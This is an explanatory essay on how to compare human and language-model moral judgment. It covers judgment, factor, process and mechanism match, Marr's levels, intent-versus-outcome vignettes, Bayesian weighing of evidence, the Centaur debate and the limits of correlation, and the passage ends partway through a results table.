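# Levels of analysis for claiming shared moral cognition between humans and language models

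## Four levels at which moral judgment can be compared

Moral psychologists study how people tell right from wrong by giving them short written cases and recording their answers. Researchers now run many of these experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models' answers often agree with people's. This agreement may suggest that people and models share some part of their moral cognition, meaning the process that leads from a description of an act to a verdict on it. A claim of shared moral cognition has to specify what the two share, because two systems can reach the same verdicts in almost entirely different ways.

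In *Moral reasoning*, Tsoi and Young (2018) describe a character named Grace who puts a white powder into her friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar when it is poison. Suppose a hundred people rate how wrong Grace's action was and mostly excuse her, and a language model gives the same low rating. Someone who then says "the model judges as we do" could mean any of four things.

The weakest level is *judgment match*, where the model gives the same moral judgments as people for the same cases. If people and the model both give Grace a low rating, their judgments match, even if the model's rating has a poor basis. For instance, the model could rate her low because stories about friends and coffee rarely end in condemnation in the text it learned from.

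*Factor match* is a stronger claim. It holds when the features of a case that change people's judgments change the model's judgments in the same direction and proportion. Testing it requires changing details of Grace's story. If she thinks the powder is poison, people condemn her even when it turns out to be sugar. The model would also have to judge her more harshly for that belief, and the effect of her belief relative to the effect of her friend being poisoned would have to be similar in the model and in people.

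Neither claim concerns the route from story to rating. A person might work out what Grace believed, work out what she caused, and then weigh the one against the other. There is *process match* if the model reaches its judgment through the same kinds of intermediate representations and steps as people do, so that something inside it stands for Grace's false belief and the rating depends on that something. (Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they map inputs to the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same procedure.)

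*Mechanism match* means that the parts of the model that carry out the steps correspond, in organization and causal role, to parts of the human brain. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, helps to keep track of beliefs like Grace's. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, briefly disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, and beliefs then counted for less in participants' moral judgments. In particular, as Tsoi and Young report, participants became more lenient towards people who had tried to do harm and failed. To claim mechanism match, a researcher would need to find a component of the model with a comparable job and a comparable place among the other components.

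### How a moral-judgment experiment works

A *vignette* is a short written case. An experimenter writes it in several versions, or conditions, that differ in only one or two features. Participants answer a question about each version, usually on a numbered scale. Because the rest of the text is the same, the experimenter can attribute a difference in average rating to the feature that changed.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) illustrates the method. In one story, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The story varies whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only to weld the metal, whether she thinks the heat will travel down to the hand or that the weld will hurt nobody, and whether the metal burns the hand or the partner happens to let go in time. These variations make eight conditions, and Cushman wrote eight such stories,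 for a total of 64 texts. Each participant read eight texts online, one from every story and one in every condition. Some participants rated how wrong the behavior was, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"), and others rated how much blame the person deserved, with 160 people answering each question. Cushman discarded anyone who had answered a question in under four seconds. He analyzed the average rating of each text, so that a result had to hold across stories.

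Much of the field uses a smaller design with two features, the actor's intention and the outcome. *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) crossed what a character believed she was doing with what happened, which gives four versions of Grace's story. The table lists them with invented wrongness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a human sample and a model.

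| Version | Grace believes it is | It is | People (fictitious) | Model (fictitious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Intentional harm | poison | poison | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The model in the table agrees with people on three versions out of four, including the accident. A test using only the original story would have shown perfect agreement. A *factor weight* is how much a judgment changes, on average, when one feature changes and the others stay fixed or balanced. The weight for intention is the average of the rise from the neutral act to attempted harm and the rise from accidental to intentional harm. People's weights are 4.5 points for intention and 1.0 for outcome, while the model's are both 2.75. The model also shows an *interaction*, meaning that the effect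 of one feature depends on the other. A bad outcome adds 1 point to its judgment when Grace is innocent and 4.5 when she is guilty, whereas for people it adds 1 point either way.

### What people do with intention and outcome

The real human results show the same tendency as the human column. People give more weight to the belief than to the outcome, and they judge attempted harm as less permissible than accidental harm. Tsoi and Young add that people often judge a failed attempt to be just as wrong as a successful one.

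Outcomes still affect moral judgment. Young (2011) notes that people usually see someone who causes harm by accident as morally worse than someone with the same intentions who causes none, a pattern philosophers discuss as moral luck. Young and Saxe (2009) point out that young children, and even some adults, may blame someone like Grace heavily. So "what people judge" is an average over people who do not all agree, including about the accident.

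How much the outcome counts depends on the question. Cushman ran his stories with four different questions and worked out how much of the variability in ratings each feature explained:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

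In a balanced design with two versions of each feature, the share of variability that a feature explains grows with the square of its weight, so these percentages can be converted into relative factor weights. Belief moves wrongness ratings about four and a half times as far as the outcome does (the square root of 62/3), and blame ratings about one and a half times as far. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) likewise treats wrongness, blame and punishment as judgments that weight mental states and outcomes differently, so comparing people's blame ratings with a model's wrongness ratings would be of little use. The conditions of judging matter too. According to the research summary in *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments and Decision Processes*, people under cognitive load (when something else takes up part of their attention) may rely more on the outcome than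 usual.

Cushman's work also shows why weights don't determine which process produced a judgment. On one account of blame, people combine what the agent caused with what she intended and reach a single verdict. On the account he favors, two processes compete. One traces the harm to whoever caused it, and the other evaluates the act by the agent's state of mind. To tell these accounts apart, he needed a new condition. Jenny tries to burn her partner and the partner lets go, as before, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. It seems odd that this accident should make Jenny less blameworthy. Two competing processes could explain it, because there is now a harm to trace, and its cause is not Jenny.

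People did blame her less, and wanted less punishment for her, than when nobody got hurt. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variability in blame, whereas the outcome had explained 22% in the first experiment. The pattern for wrongness hardly changed, with belief explaining 64%, desire 18% and cause 6%. These ratings alone are good evidence, though not proof, of two processes. So behavior can provide evidence about process, but here that required a condition for which the two accounts made different predictions.

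### How a language model turns a vignette into a rating

A researcher gives a model the vignette, the question and the scale as one piece of text. The model splits the text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using information from other tokens. The intermediate numbers, called *activations*, change with the input, while the model's parameters, the billions of connection strengths set during training, stay the same. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

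The researcher can have the model write its answer, often many times, and record the digit each time, or can take the probabilities of the digits directly. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.3, "2" a probability of 0.5 and "3" a probability of 0.2, its average rating is 1.9. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the rating then also depends on that text.

The parameters come from two phases of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This can affect its answers on other tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30"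 more often. Models also give moral ratings as numbers, so some apparent leniency or severity might reflect how often certain numbers appear in the training text. This is a guess by analogy, and newer models may be less affected.

*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Moral answers are among the things developers shape most deliberately in this phase. Ku and colleagues warn that the resulting answers may not reflect the model's internal representations. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 advised against stereotyping. But when given a list of words to assign to "Julia" or "Ben", it often linked Julia with home and wedding and Ben with office and management. The direct answer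 alone would have given a misleading picture of the model's associations, and the same could be true of a model that has learned to speak kindly of people who make mistakes.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain the same system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how physical parts carry them out. *Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis for Explaining Information-Processing Mechanisms* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) retells Marr's example of an adding machine. At the computational level, the machine adds numbers. The algorithmic level specifies whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the implementation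 level specifies whether it is made of cogs or transistors. All three levels describe the whole machine, so a lower level is a different kind of explanation, not a smaller part of the machine.

Process match belongs at the algorithmic level, and mechanism match belongs mostly at the implementation level. Brain cells and computer chips have no physical parts in common, so one can compare only how their parts connect and what they do. Bechtel and Shagrir place patterns of organization that work in many different materials at the algorithmic level, so mechanism match belongs partly there too.

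The top level is the computational level, which Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, takes to cover the relation between inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. Judgment match belongs at this level, though only weakly, because agreement on a set of vignettes gives some points on the input-output function and little information about the function between them.

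Factor match falls between Marr's first two levels. Factor weights describe the shape of the input-output function, and researchers estimate them from outputs alone, which puts them near the computational level. They also narrow down the possible algorithms, because a procedure that ignored everything about Grace's belief could not produce a large weight for belief. But they do not identify a single algorithm because, as Love puts it, numerous algorithms can generate the same output. A system that scores the belief and the outcome and adds the scores would show the weights in the human column above, and so would one that finds the most similar stories in a large store of human verdicts and returns their average rating.

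Another reason to keep factor match out of the algorithmic level is that "belief" and "outcome" are the experimenter's names for the differences between the versions. A model could respond to the word "poison" in a sentence about what Grace thinks without representing anyone's belief, and the experimenter would still attribute the effect to belief.

Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models. At the computational level, they look at the training objective, chiefly next-token prediction. At the algorithmic level, they infer representations and processes from behavior such as systematic errors and similarity judgments. At the implementation level, they study artificial neurons, circuits and activations. If the problem a model solves is to continue text as its training rewarded, and the problem a person solves is, say, whom to trust, then the two could have identical factor weights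 and still differ at the computational level, because their computations serve different purposes. Comparing ratings alone would miss this difference.

Ku and colleagues concede that both boundaries between levels are blurry. Neural networks mix algorithm with implementation, and some recent work in cognitive science applies the idea of an optimal solution, which belongs to the computational level, to the algorithm itself. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, goes further. She calls the scheme a leaky abstraction when applied to language models and says that drawing the line between levels "tends to be a choice that needs to be argued for". One could count the processors in a data center as the implementation and the whole trained network as the algorithm, which would move much of what Ku and colleagues put on the bottom level up one.

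The objection is sound, but it doesn't undermine the four kinds of match, because each is based on a different comparison: answers, effects of features, intermediate steps, or parts. For mechanism match, the relevant parts are those of the trained network, as in Ku and colleagues' scheme, since people who compare a model's moral judgment with a person's aren't asking about the hardware.

### The intent claim

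The *intent claim*, the running example from here on, is that models, like people, judge harm by the actor's intention as well as by the outcome. Grace's case is one instance of it. "Intention" here covers both what the actor believes and what she wants. Cushman varied these separately, but the two-by-two design does not separate them.

The claim is limited to harm because people rely less on intention when they judge what psychologists call purity violations, such as incest. In one experiment that Tsoi and Young describe, participants thought it worse to almost sleep with an actual sibling, before a fire alarm interrupted, than to sleep with someone wrongly believed to be a sibling. The human findings on harm are firm enough to give the claim some content. If it holds for a model at the level of factor match, the model's ratings should depend more on the actor's belief than on the outcome,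 and the outcome should matter more when the question is how much blame the actor deserves than when it is how wrong the act was.

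## How to state the claim and what would support it

The statement "models share our moral intuitions" is too vague to test, since a supporter can point to any agreement and a critic to any disagreement. A researcher who wants evidence to count for or against it has five things to settle, preferably before collecting data:

1. Choose the level of the claimed similarity. Most existing evidence bears on only one. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, report that evaluations of models' moral competence mostly check whether the models match human judgments, so a claim about factor weights or process will usually need new experiments.
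2. Name the human finding and the people it describes. "People care about intentions" is not a finding. Cushman's breakdown of wrongness ratings, from people who took part online, is one. A model could match these participants without matching young children or people from another culture.
3. Name the model version and give the exact prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an experiment with dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which the researchers changed only how the prompt labeled the options. Even very slight changes could alter the conclusions about a model's moral preferences. The models included one from the Llama 2 family of 2023, and newer ones may be steadier, but nobody should assume so without checking.
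4. State the range of cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people where people largely agreed with one another, and did much worse where people were divided. Agreement about clear cases like Grace's is therefore weak evidence about contested ones.
5. Name the rival explanation that the evidence has to rule out. For judgment match, the rival might be that the model is lenient towards everybody, which would make it agree with people about accidents. For factor match, it might be that the model reacts to words such as "poison". For process match, the main rival is imitation: the model has learned from human text which verdicts people give, but not to reach them as people do.

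The table states the intent claim at each level, with Cushman's stories as the cases.

| Level | The intent claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment match | On each of the 64 texts, the model's average wrongness rating is within half a point of the human average. | The model rates attempted harm as mildly as a neutral act. |
| Factor match | Belief moves the model's wrongness ratings about four and a half times as far as the outcome does, and its blame ratings about one and a half times as far. | Belief and outcome have equal weights, or the ratio is the same for wrongness and blame. |
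| Process match | The model represents what the agent believes and what she causes, and its rating depends on both representations. | Changing the model's representation of the belief leaves the rating as it was. |
| Mechanism match | One component tracks beliefs across many stories, has a place among the other components like that of the right temporoparietal junction in the brain, and makes the model more lenient towards failed attempts when a researcher disrupts it. | No component has this role, or disrupting it shifts all ratings alike. |

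The half-point margin is arbitrary. A better one would come from the human data. If two random halves of the participants differ by, say, 0.4 points on a typical text, it makes little sense to demand that a model come closer than that.

A model can meet one of these versions without meeting the ones before it. For example, a model that used only the middle of the scale, rating wicked acts 5 and innocent ones 3, would often miss people's ratings but could still weigh belief against outcome in the same proportion as people. A model could also take the same steps as people but give belief less weight at the last step, which would be a process match without a factor match.

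### Same judgments, different procedures

Long before language models existed, cognitive scientists distinguished a system's judgments from the procedures that produce them. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, trace the distinction between weak equivalence (of outputs) and strong equivalence (of procedure) to Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote about computer models of the mind. For Pylyshyn, strongly equivalent systems must have the same *functional architecture* as well as the same algorithm.

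LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains that a functional architecture provides the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. For example, two machines might both add long numbers column by column and carry the tens, but one has a part that adds two digits in a single operation, while the other has to count up one at a time. They use the same algorithm on different architectures, so Pylyshyn would not call them strongly equivalent.

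In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn proposed a way to tell the algorithm from the fixed architecture in people. An operation belongs to the architecture only if a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge can't influence it. Working out what Grace believed is probably part of the algorithm, since a reader who knows that she hates her friend may reach a different answer.

Richardson and colleagues give Pylyshyn's standard a new name, "hard equivalence", and set it aside as too demanding for comparing a brain with a language model. They use "strong equivalence" to mean a match on seven features of problem-solving, such as making and revising attempts, tolerating uncertainty and answering to other people. These features suit months of work on a proof better than a rating someone gives after reading a few sentences. The process match that the intent claim needs lies between the two standards,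 since it doesn't require the same basic operations.

*Multiple realizability* is the philosophical idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or carry out the same mental process. So the fact that a model runs on chips is no argument against process match. But different procedures can also produce the same ratings, so nobody can infer the procedure from the ratings.

Two procedures that agree on familiar cases may still disagree on others. The system that adds scores for belief and outcome and the one that looks up similar stories could give identical ratings to an ordinary poisoning story, but the look-up system would have little basis for rating a story unlike any it has stored.

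### Imitation as the rival explanation

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which includes many moral judgments about accidents, crimes and betrayals. A model could learn from this text to give human-like ratings in several ways without using the procedure people use.

A model's training data may include the experiment itself, because the vignettes of moral psychology appear in published papers, often alongside the average ratings. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, makes this point in an article about a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, including the Birmingham philosopher Joshua May. According to the article, models have essentially memorized the internet and so already have the answers to the moral test questions that experts have written. That is surely an exaggeration, but a famous vignette is the kind of text that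 will have appeared many times in the training data.

A model may also have learned which words go with which verdicts. Phrases like "had no idea" and "by accident" tend to come before forgiving verdicts, and a model that had learned only this pattern would excuse Grace.

The third possibility is that the model has a flexible method for predicting what a typical reader would say about Grace. This is harder to rule out because the method would also work on new stories. But the model could predict a reader's verdict without reaching it the way the reader does, just as a pollster can forecast an election without deciding how to vote the way voters do.

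Haas and colleagues call the general difficulty the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead emphasizes models that imitate the surface of moral reasoning but have no stable commitments.

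According to UAB Reporter, their remedy is to write new questions that a model can't have seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each scenario with different wording and formats, because in one case models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

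*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) develops a related check. The method generates vignettes that vary the moral concern and the social setting, then tests whether a model still identifies the same features as morally relevant after changes to details that should make no moral difference.

New stories control well for memorized vignettes, and careful rewording controls fairly well for word associations. For example, a reworded story could convey Grace's innocence by describing who refilled the sugar jar while she was out of the room, without mentioning what she thought. Neither method rules out that the model is good at predicting how typical readers respond, because such a model would do well on new stories and might be quite stable under rewording.

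### How far a result should change the estimate

Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much a result supports process match over imitation. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a model judges harm by the same process as people. She runs the experiment with Grace's four stories and finds the human effect: attempted harm gets harsher ratings than accidental harm. If the process is shared, she would expect this result with probability 0.95. But she would expect it with probability 0.90 even if the process isn't shared, because the model has learned from so much human writing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared process is now

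0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 share the human process. The effect shows up in 190 of those 200 and in 720 of the other 800. Of the 910 models that show the effect, only 190, or about 21%, share the process.

Now suppose she has a *discriminating test*, one whose result is much more likely if the claimed similarity holds than if it does not. The probability of passing is 0.80 for a model that shares the process and 0.20 for one that does not. The table compares the two experiments, each starting from a prior probability of 0.20.

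| Result (fictitious) | Probability if shared | Probability if not shared | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human effect replicates | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Human effect fails to replicate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Model passes discriminating test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model fails discriminating test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

How strongly a result supports the claim depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in its row. This ratio is about 1.06 for the successful replication and 4 for the passed test. Even if each replication were independent evidence, it would take 26 of them to make up the difference and reach 0.50. They wouldn't be independent, because the same training text could explain them all.

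The final estimate also depends on the starting one. After the model passes a test, a skeptic who starts at 0.05 should move to about 0.17, while someone who starts at 0.50 should move to 0.80. They would still disagree about the model, but they could agree beforehand on which test is worth running.

In practice, the hardest number to justify is the 0.20 for models that don't share the process. Cushman's story in which Jenny's partner gets burned by a second piece of metal can help rule out a system that simply adds up belief and outcome, since that system would not blame Jenny less. But a model may have read the result, which Cushman published in 2008, or could have picked up the pattern from people's writing about real events, if it appears there too. So a result that separates two theories of human judgment may still be poor at separating the human process from an imitation of its products.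 One way to check the 0.20 is to give the test to systems that certainly lack the human process, such as a program that rates stories by keywords, and see how often they pass.

### The dispute over Centaur

Cognitive scientists are already arguing about this inference in the case of Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues built to predict human behavior in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means they trained it further, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices from 160 experiments on decision-making, memory, learning and other topics. They transcribed each experiment into ordinary language, with a participant's whole session as one text. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small number of additional ones.

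Centaur predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made its internal activations more similar to human brain activity. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, think this conclusion involves an "ascription fallacy", which means taking human-level performance as a sign of human-like mechanisms and then explaining the machine's output with the theory that explains the human output. They give three reasons. Centaur's training rewarded agreement with human choices, so the agreement is unsurprising whatever mechanism produces it. Many different internal organizations could produce the same choices. And the similarity to brain activity may arise without any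 shared computation, because people and the model deal with the same task descriptions.

They tested their doubts on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice that may bring a reward. They told other language models how the task was structured but did not fine-tune them on it. Some of these models fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the special training were also highly similar to brain-imaging data.

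These results are good evidence that fine-tuning on human choices isn't needed for the fit. They are weaker evidence that Centaur lacks human-like processes, because the comparison models were also language models trained on human text. Unless we already know whether those models share some human process, we can't use their success to estimate how often a system without it would succeed. Da Pelo and colleagues rely here on their view that such models differ too much from people in structure. They assess this with the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which rates a system on how far its design follows the structure of human cognition, how general it is, and how well its performance matches people's.

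Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that bears more directly on process. Centaur often went on fitting people's choices when researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. People who had read the misleading instructions would presumably have chosen differently, so the model doesn't seem to use what the instructions mean. Its match with people also broke down after slight changes of wording that altered the task for people but not for the model. (The same check is possible with reworded moral vignettes.)

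Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition, but they credit it with some process similarity. On process-level measures, it behaved more like people than agents built from the most capable models did, though it remained distinguishable from people. Training a model directly on such measures made it more human-like on the training tasks but led to little improvement on new ones.

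Their phrase "at most" is apt, because a model that gives the usual answer when the instructions have changed isn't even weakly equivalent to people across the changed tasks. Any claim of a match, including weak equivalence, holds over a stated range of inputs. None of this transfers directly to the intent claim, because Centaur was trained on laboratory choices and the models in most moral studies are general-purpose assistants. But the objection to inferring process from fit applies to both, and it seems to me hard to answer with more data of the same kind.

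### Reasons to expect some convergence

The starting estimate of 0.20 is also open to dispute, and linguists have had a similar argument about language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentaries on their case that language models can inform linguistics. They reject the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words, because the same logic would imply that people, who learn language from sounds, can represent only sound patterns. They also cite experiments that found grammatical structure inside models and confirmed, by intervening on it, that it affects the output.

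Resnik, one of the commentators, asks readers to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading all the text ever written. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful, partly because of the *contravariance principle*, the idea that harder problems have fewer workable solutions. If so, different systems that solve the same hard problem will tend to resemble each other. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, which he thinks consists of very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, syntax and meaning in a much more unified way than he supposes.

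Resnik also warns that similar abilities can rest on different mechanisms, as when sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from studying sharks. That is a good reason to study models, but it doesn't support the claim that the mechanisms are the same. Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence may be possible and still not have happened, and that researchers must say which level of explanation they mean and what evidence would bear on it.

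The argument from difficulty applies only partly to moral judgment. Tracking what each character believes is hard, and a model needs to do it to continue almost any story, so training might well lead models to represent beliefs. Weighing a belief against an outcome is easy by comparison, and many simple rules would do it, so the difficulty of the task gives no reason to expect models to use the human rule. One could reasonably start out more confident that models represent Grace's false belief than that they combine it with her friend's death as people do.

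### Moral competence and similarity to people

A model that reaches its verdicts by a different process than humans use may still be good at moral judgment. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the assumption that it must be bad *mechanistic chauvinism*. In their example, a model that had learned a general method for addition would be competent even if people use a different method, while a model that had memorized a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on sums outside the table.

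This conflicts less with the criticism of Centaur than it may seem. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether a model has an ability, while process match concerns whether it exercises that ability as people do. A model with an unfamiliar but general way of tracking intentions would have the ability but fail at process match. The two sides do disagree about the word "cognitive", which Da Pelo and colleagues apply only to systems that help explain how people think. Millière and Rathkopf would treat human abilities as a starting point for the search, not a requirement.

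They also warn against concluding too much from a model's failure. In one of their examples, researchers tested whether a model tracks grammar. Asking it which of two sentences was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to each. In another, people had seemed to outperform models on complex sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

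Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, a badly designed prompt cuts the pass rate of models that share the human process from 0.80 to 0.40 and leaves the rate for other models at 0.20. A failed test would then lower the estimate from 0.20 to 0.16, instead of to 0.06 as it would with a good prompt.

Haas and colleagues also distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A competent model would treat a lie to one's spouse differently if it kept a surprise party secret, but not if it happened on a Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, likewise describe moral competence as the capacity to identify,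 understand and respond to moral reasons, and note that recent research has reached broadly pessimistic conclusions about whether LLMs have it.

A model can become more similar to people without becoming more competent in this sense, and vice versa. Someone under cognitive load may rely more on the outcome than usual, and a model that copied this tendency would resemble people more closely without responding any better to moral reasons. A model that ignored luck entirely might be more competent by some philosophers' standards but less like the people in Cushman's experiments.

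Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score how models identify, weigh and combine morally relevant features against a baseline from ethicists, not from ordinary participants. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a measure with no human baseline. A high score on either would interest someone deciding whether to rely on a model's advice, but neither is designed to test the intent claim, which is about what people actually do.

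### Which human process?

A claim of process match also needs a description of the human process, and psychologists don't agree on one. According to *dual-process theory*, which Joshua Greene developed for moral judgment, fast emotional responses compete with slower deliberate reasoning. Response times are part of the evidence for this theory. According to the *moral grammar* account of John Mikhail and others, people unconsciously analyze an act into causes, intentions and side effects and apply rules to the result, much as speakers apply grammatical rules they can't state. *Action-outcome* accounts, which Cushman and others have proposed, distinguish the value people attach to a type of action from the value they attach to its expected consequences.

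Researchers would look for different things in a model given the story about Grace, depending on which of these theories they held. A dual-process theorist would need to find something like a quick negative response to the death, which slower consideration of Grace's innocence could override. A defender of moral grammar would look for a structured description of the act that marks the friend's death as something Grace caused but didn't intend. An action-outcome theorist would look for one evaluation of putting sugar in a friend's coffee and a separate one of the friend dying.

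The choice of theory can settle the conclusion before anyone tests a model. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories about harmless but taboo acts, which people tend to condemn strongly. It starts from the premises that human moral judgment is fundamentally intuitive and driven by emotion, and that language models lack emotional experience. If both are true, and the emotion has to be felt, no pattern of ratings could establish a process match. If the moral grammar theory is right instead, a model's lack of feeling need not rule out a process match.

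Further experiments on people's judgments may not resolve the disagreement. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that the procedures people use have to be studied together with the brain processes that carry them out. Until there is more agreement, a careful researcher will name the theory a claim depends on, for example by saying that a given model matches people on Cushman's two-process account of blame for stories about physical harm. If psychologists later abandon that account, the finding about the model may still hold, but it will no longer show what the model shares with people.

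## Testing whether models give the same moral judgments as people

Much of the research on judgment match responds to a result from 2023. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, rate moral scenarios that people had already rated in earlier psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming another person. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the researchers first gave the model 16 scenarios and then tested it on 464 others. Its ratings of those 464 had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings.

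Whether a model gives the same moral judgments as people depends on what counts as the same judgment. The model could rank the cases in the same order as people, give them the same ratings, use as much of the rating scale, or vary its answers on cases that divide people. It can do some of these without the others, and a correlation between its ratings and people's mainly reflects the ordering.

### What a correlation leaves out

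The *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. If people's average rating of case i is xᵢ and the model's rating is yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all cases, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The value is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The line's slope and height don't matter, so adding two points to each of the model's ratings, or doubling them all, would not change r. The *mean absolute difference* does detect such errors. It is the average distance between the two ratings of a case, in points on the scale, regardless of which is higher.

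The table gives invented ratings of five acts, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

| Act | People (fictitious) | Model (fictitious) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's diary | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Taking the stairs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lending a neighbor a ladder | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Driving a friend to the airport | 2 | 3 | 1 |

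Both columns average 0, so the formula gives r = 20 / √(10 × 44) ≈ 0.95, the same as Dillion's result. Yet every one of the model's ratings is wrong, with a mean absolute difference of 1.6 points. The model also gives the ladder and the drive to the airport the same score, although people rate the drive as better.

In a study reported in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different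 scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas the human ratings took 57 different values.

Averaging may explain part of that last contrast, because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere between two whole numbers and a single answer usually can't. The clumping still matters, because when a model gives two situations the same score, we can't tell from the scores which one people think is worse.

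### Rewordings that change the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models in studies like Dillion's were responding to familiar wording. They reworded 30 of Dillion's scenarios slightly to change their meaning. Sometimes they changed a single letter, so that a person who cut the beard off a local elder "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

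The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 to +4. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that surprising words were not errors, as well as some rated examples. The researchers ran each query ten times.

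| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average shift between versions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
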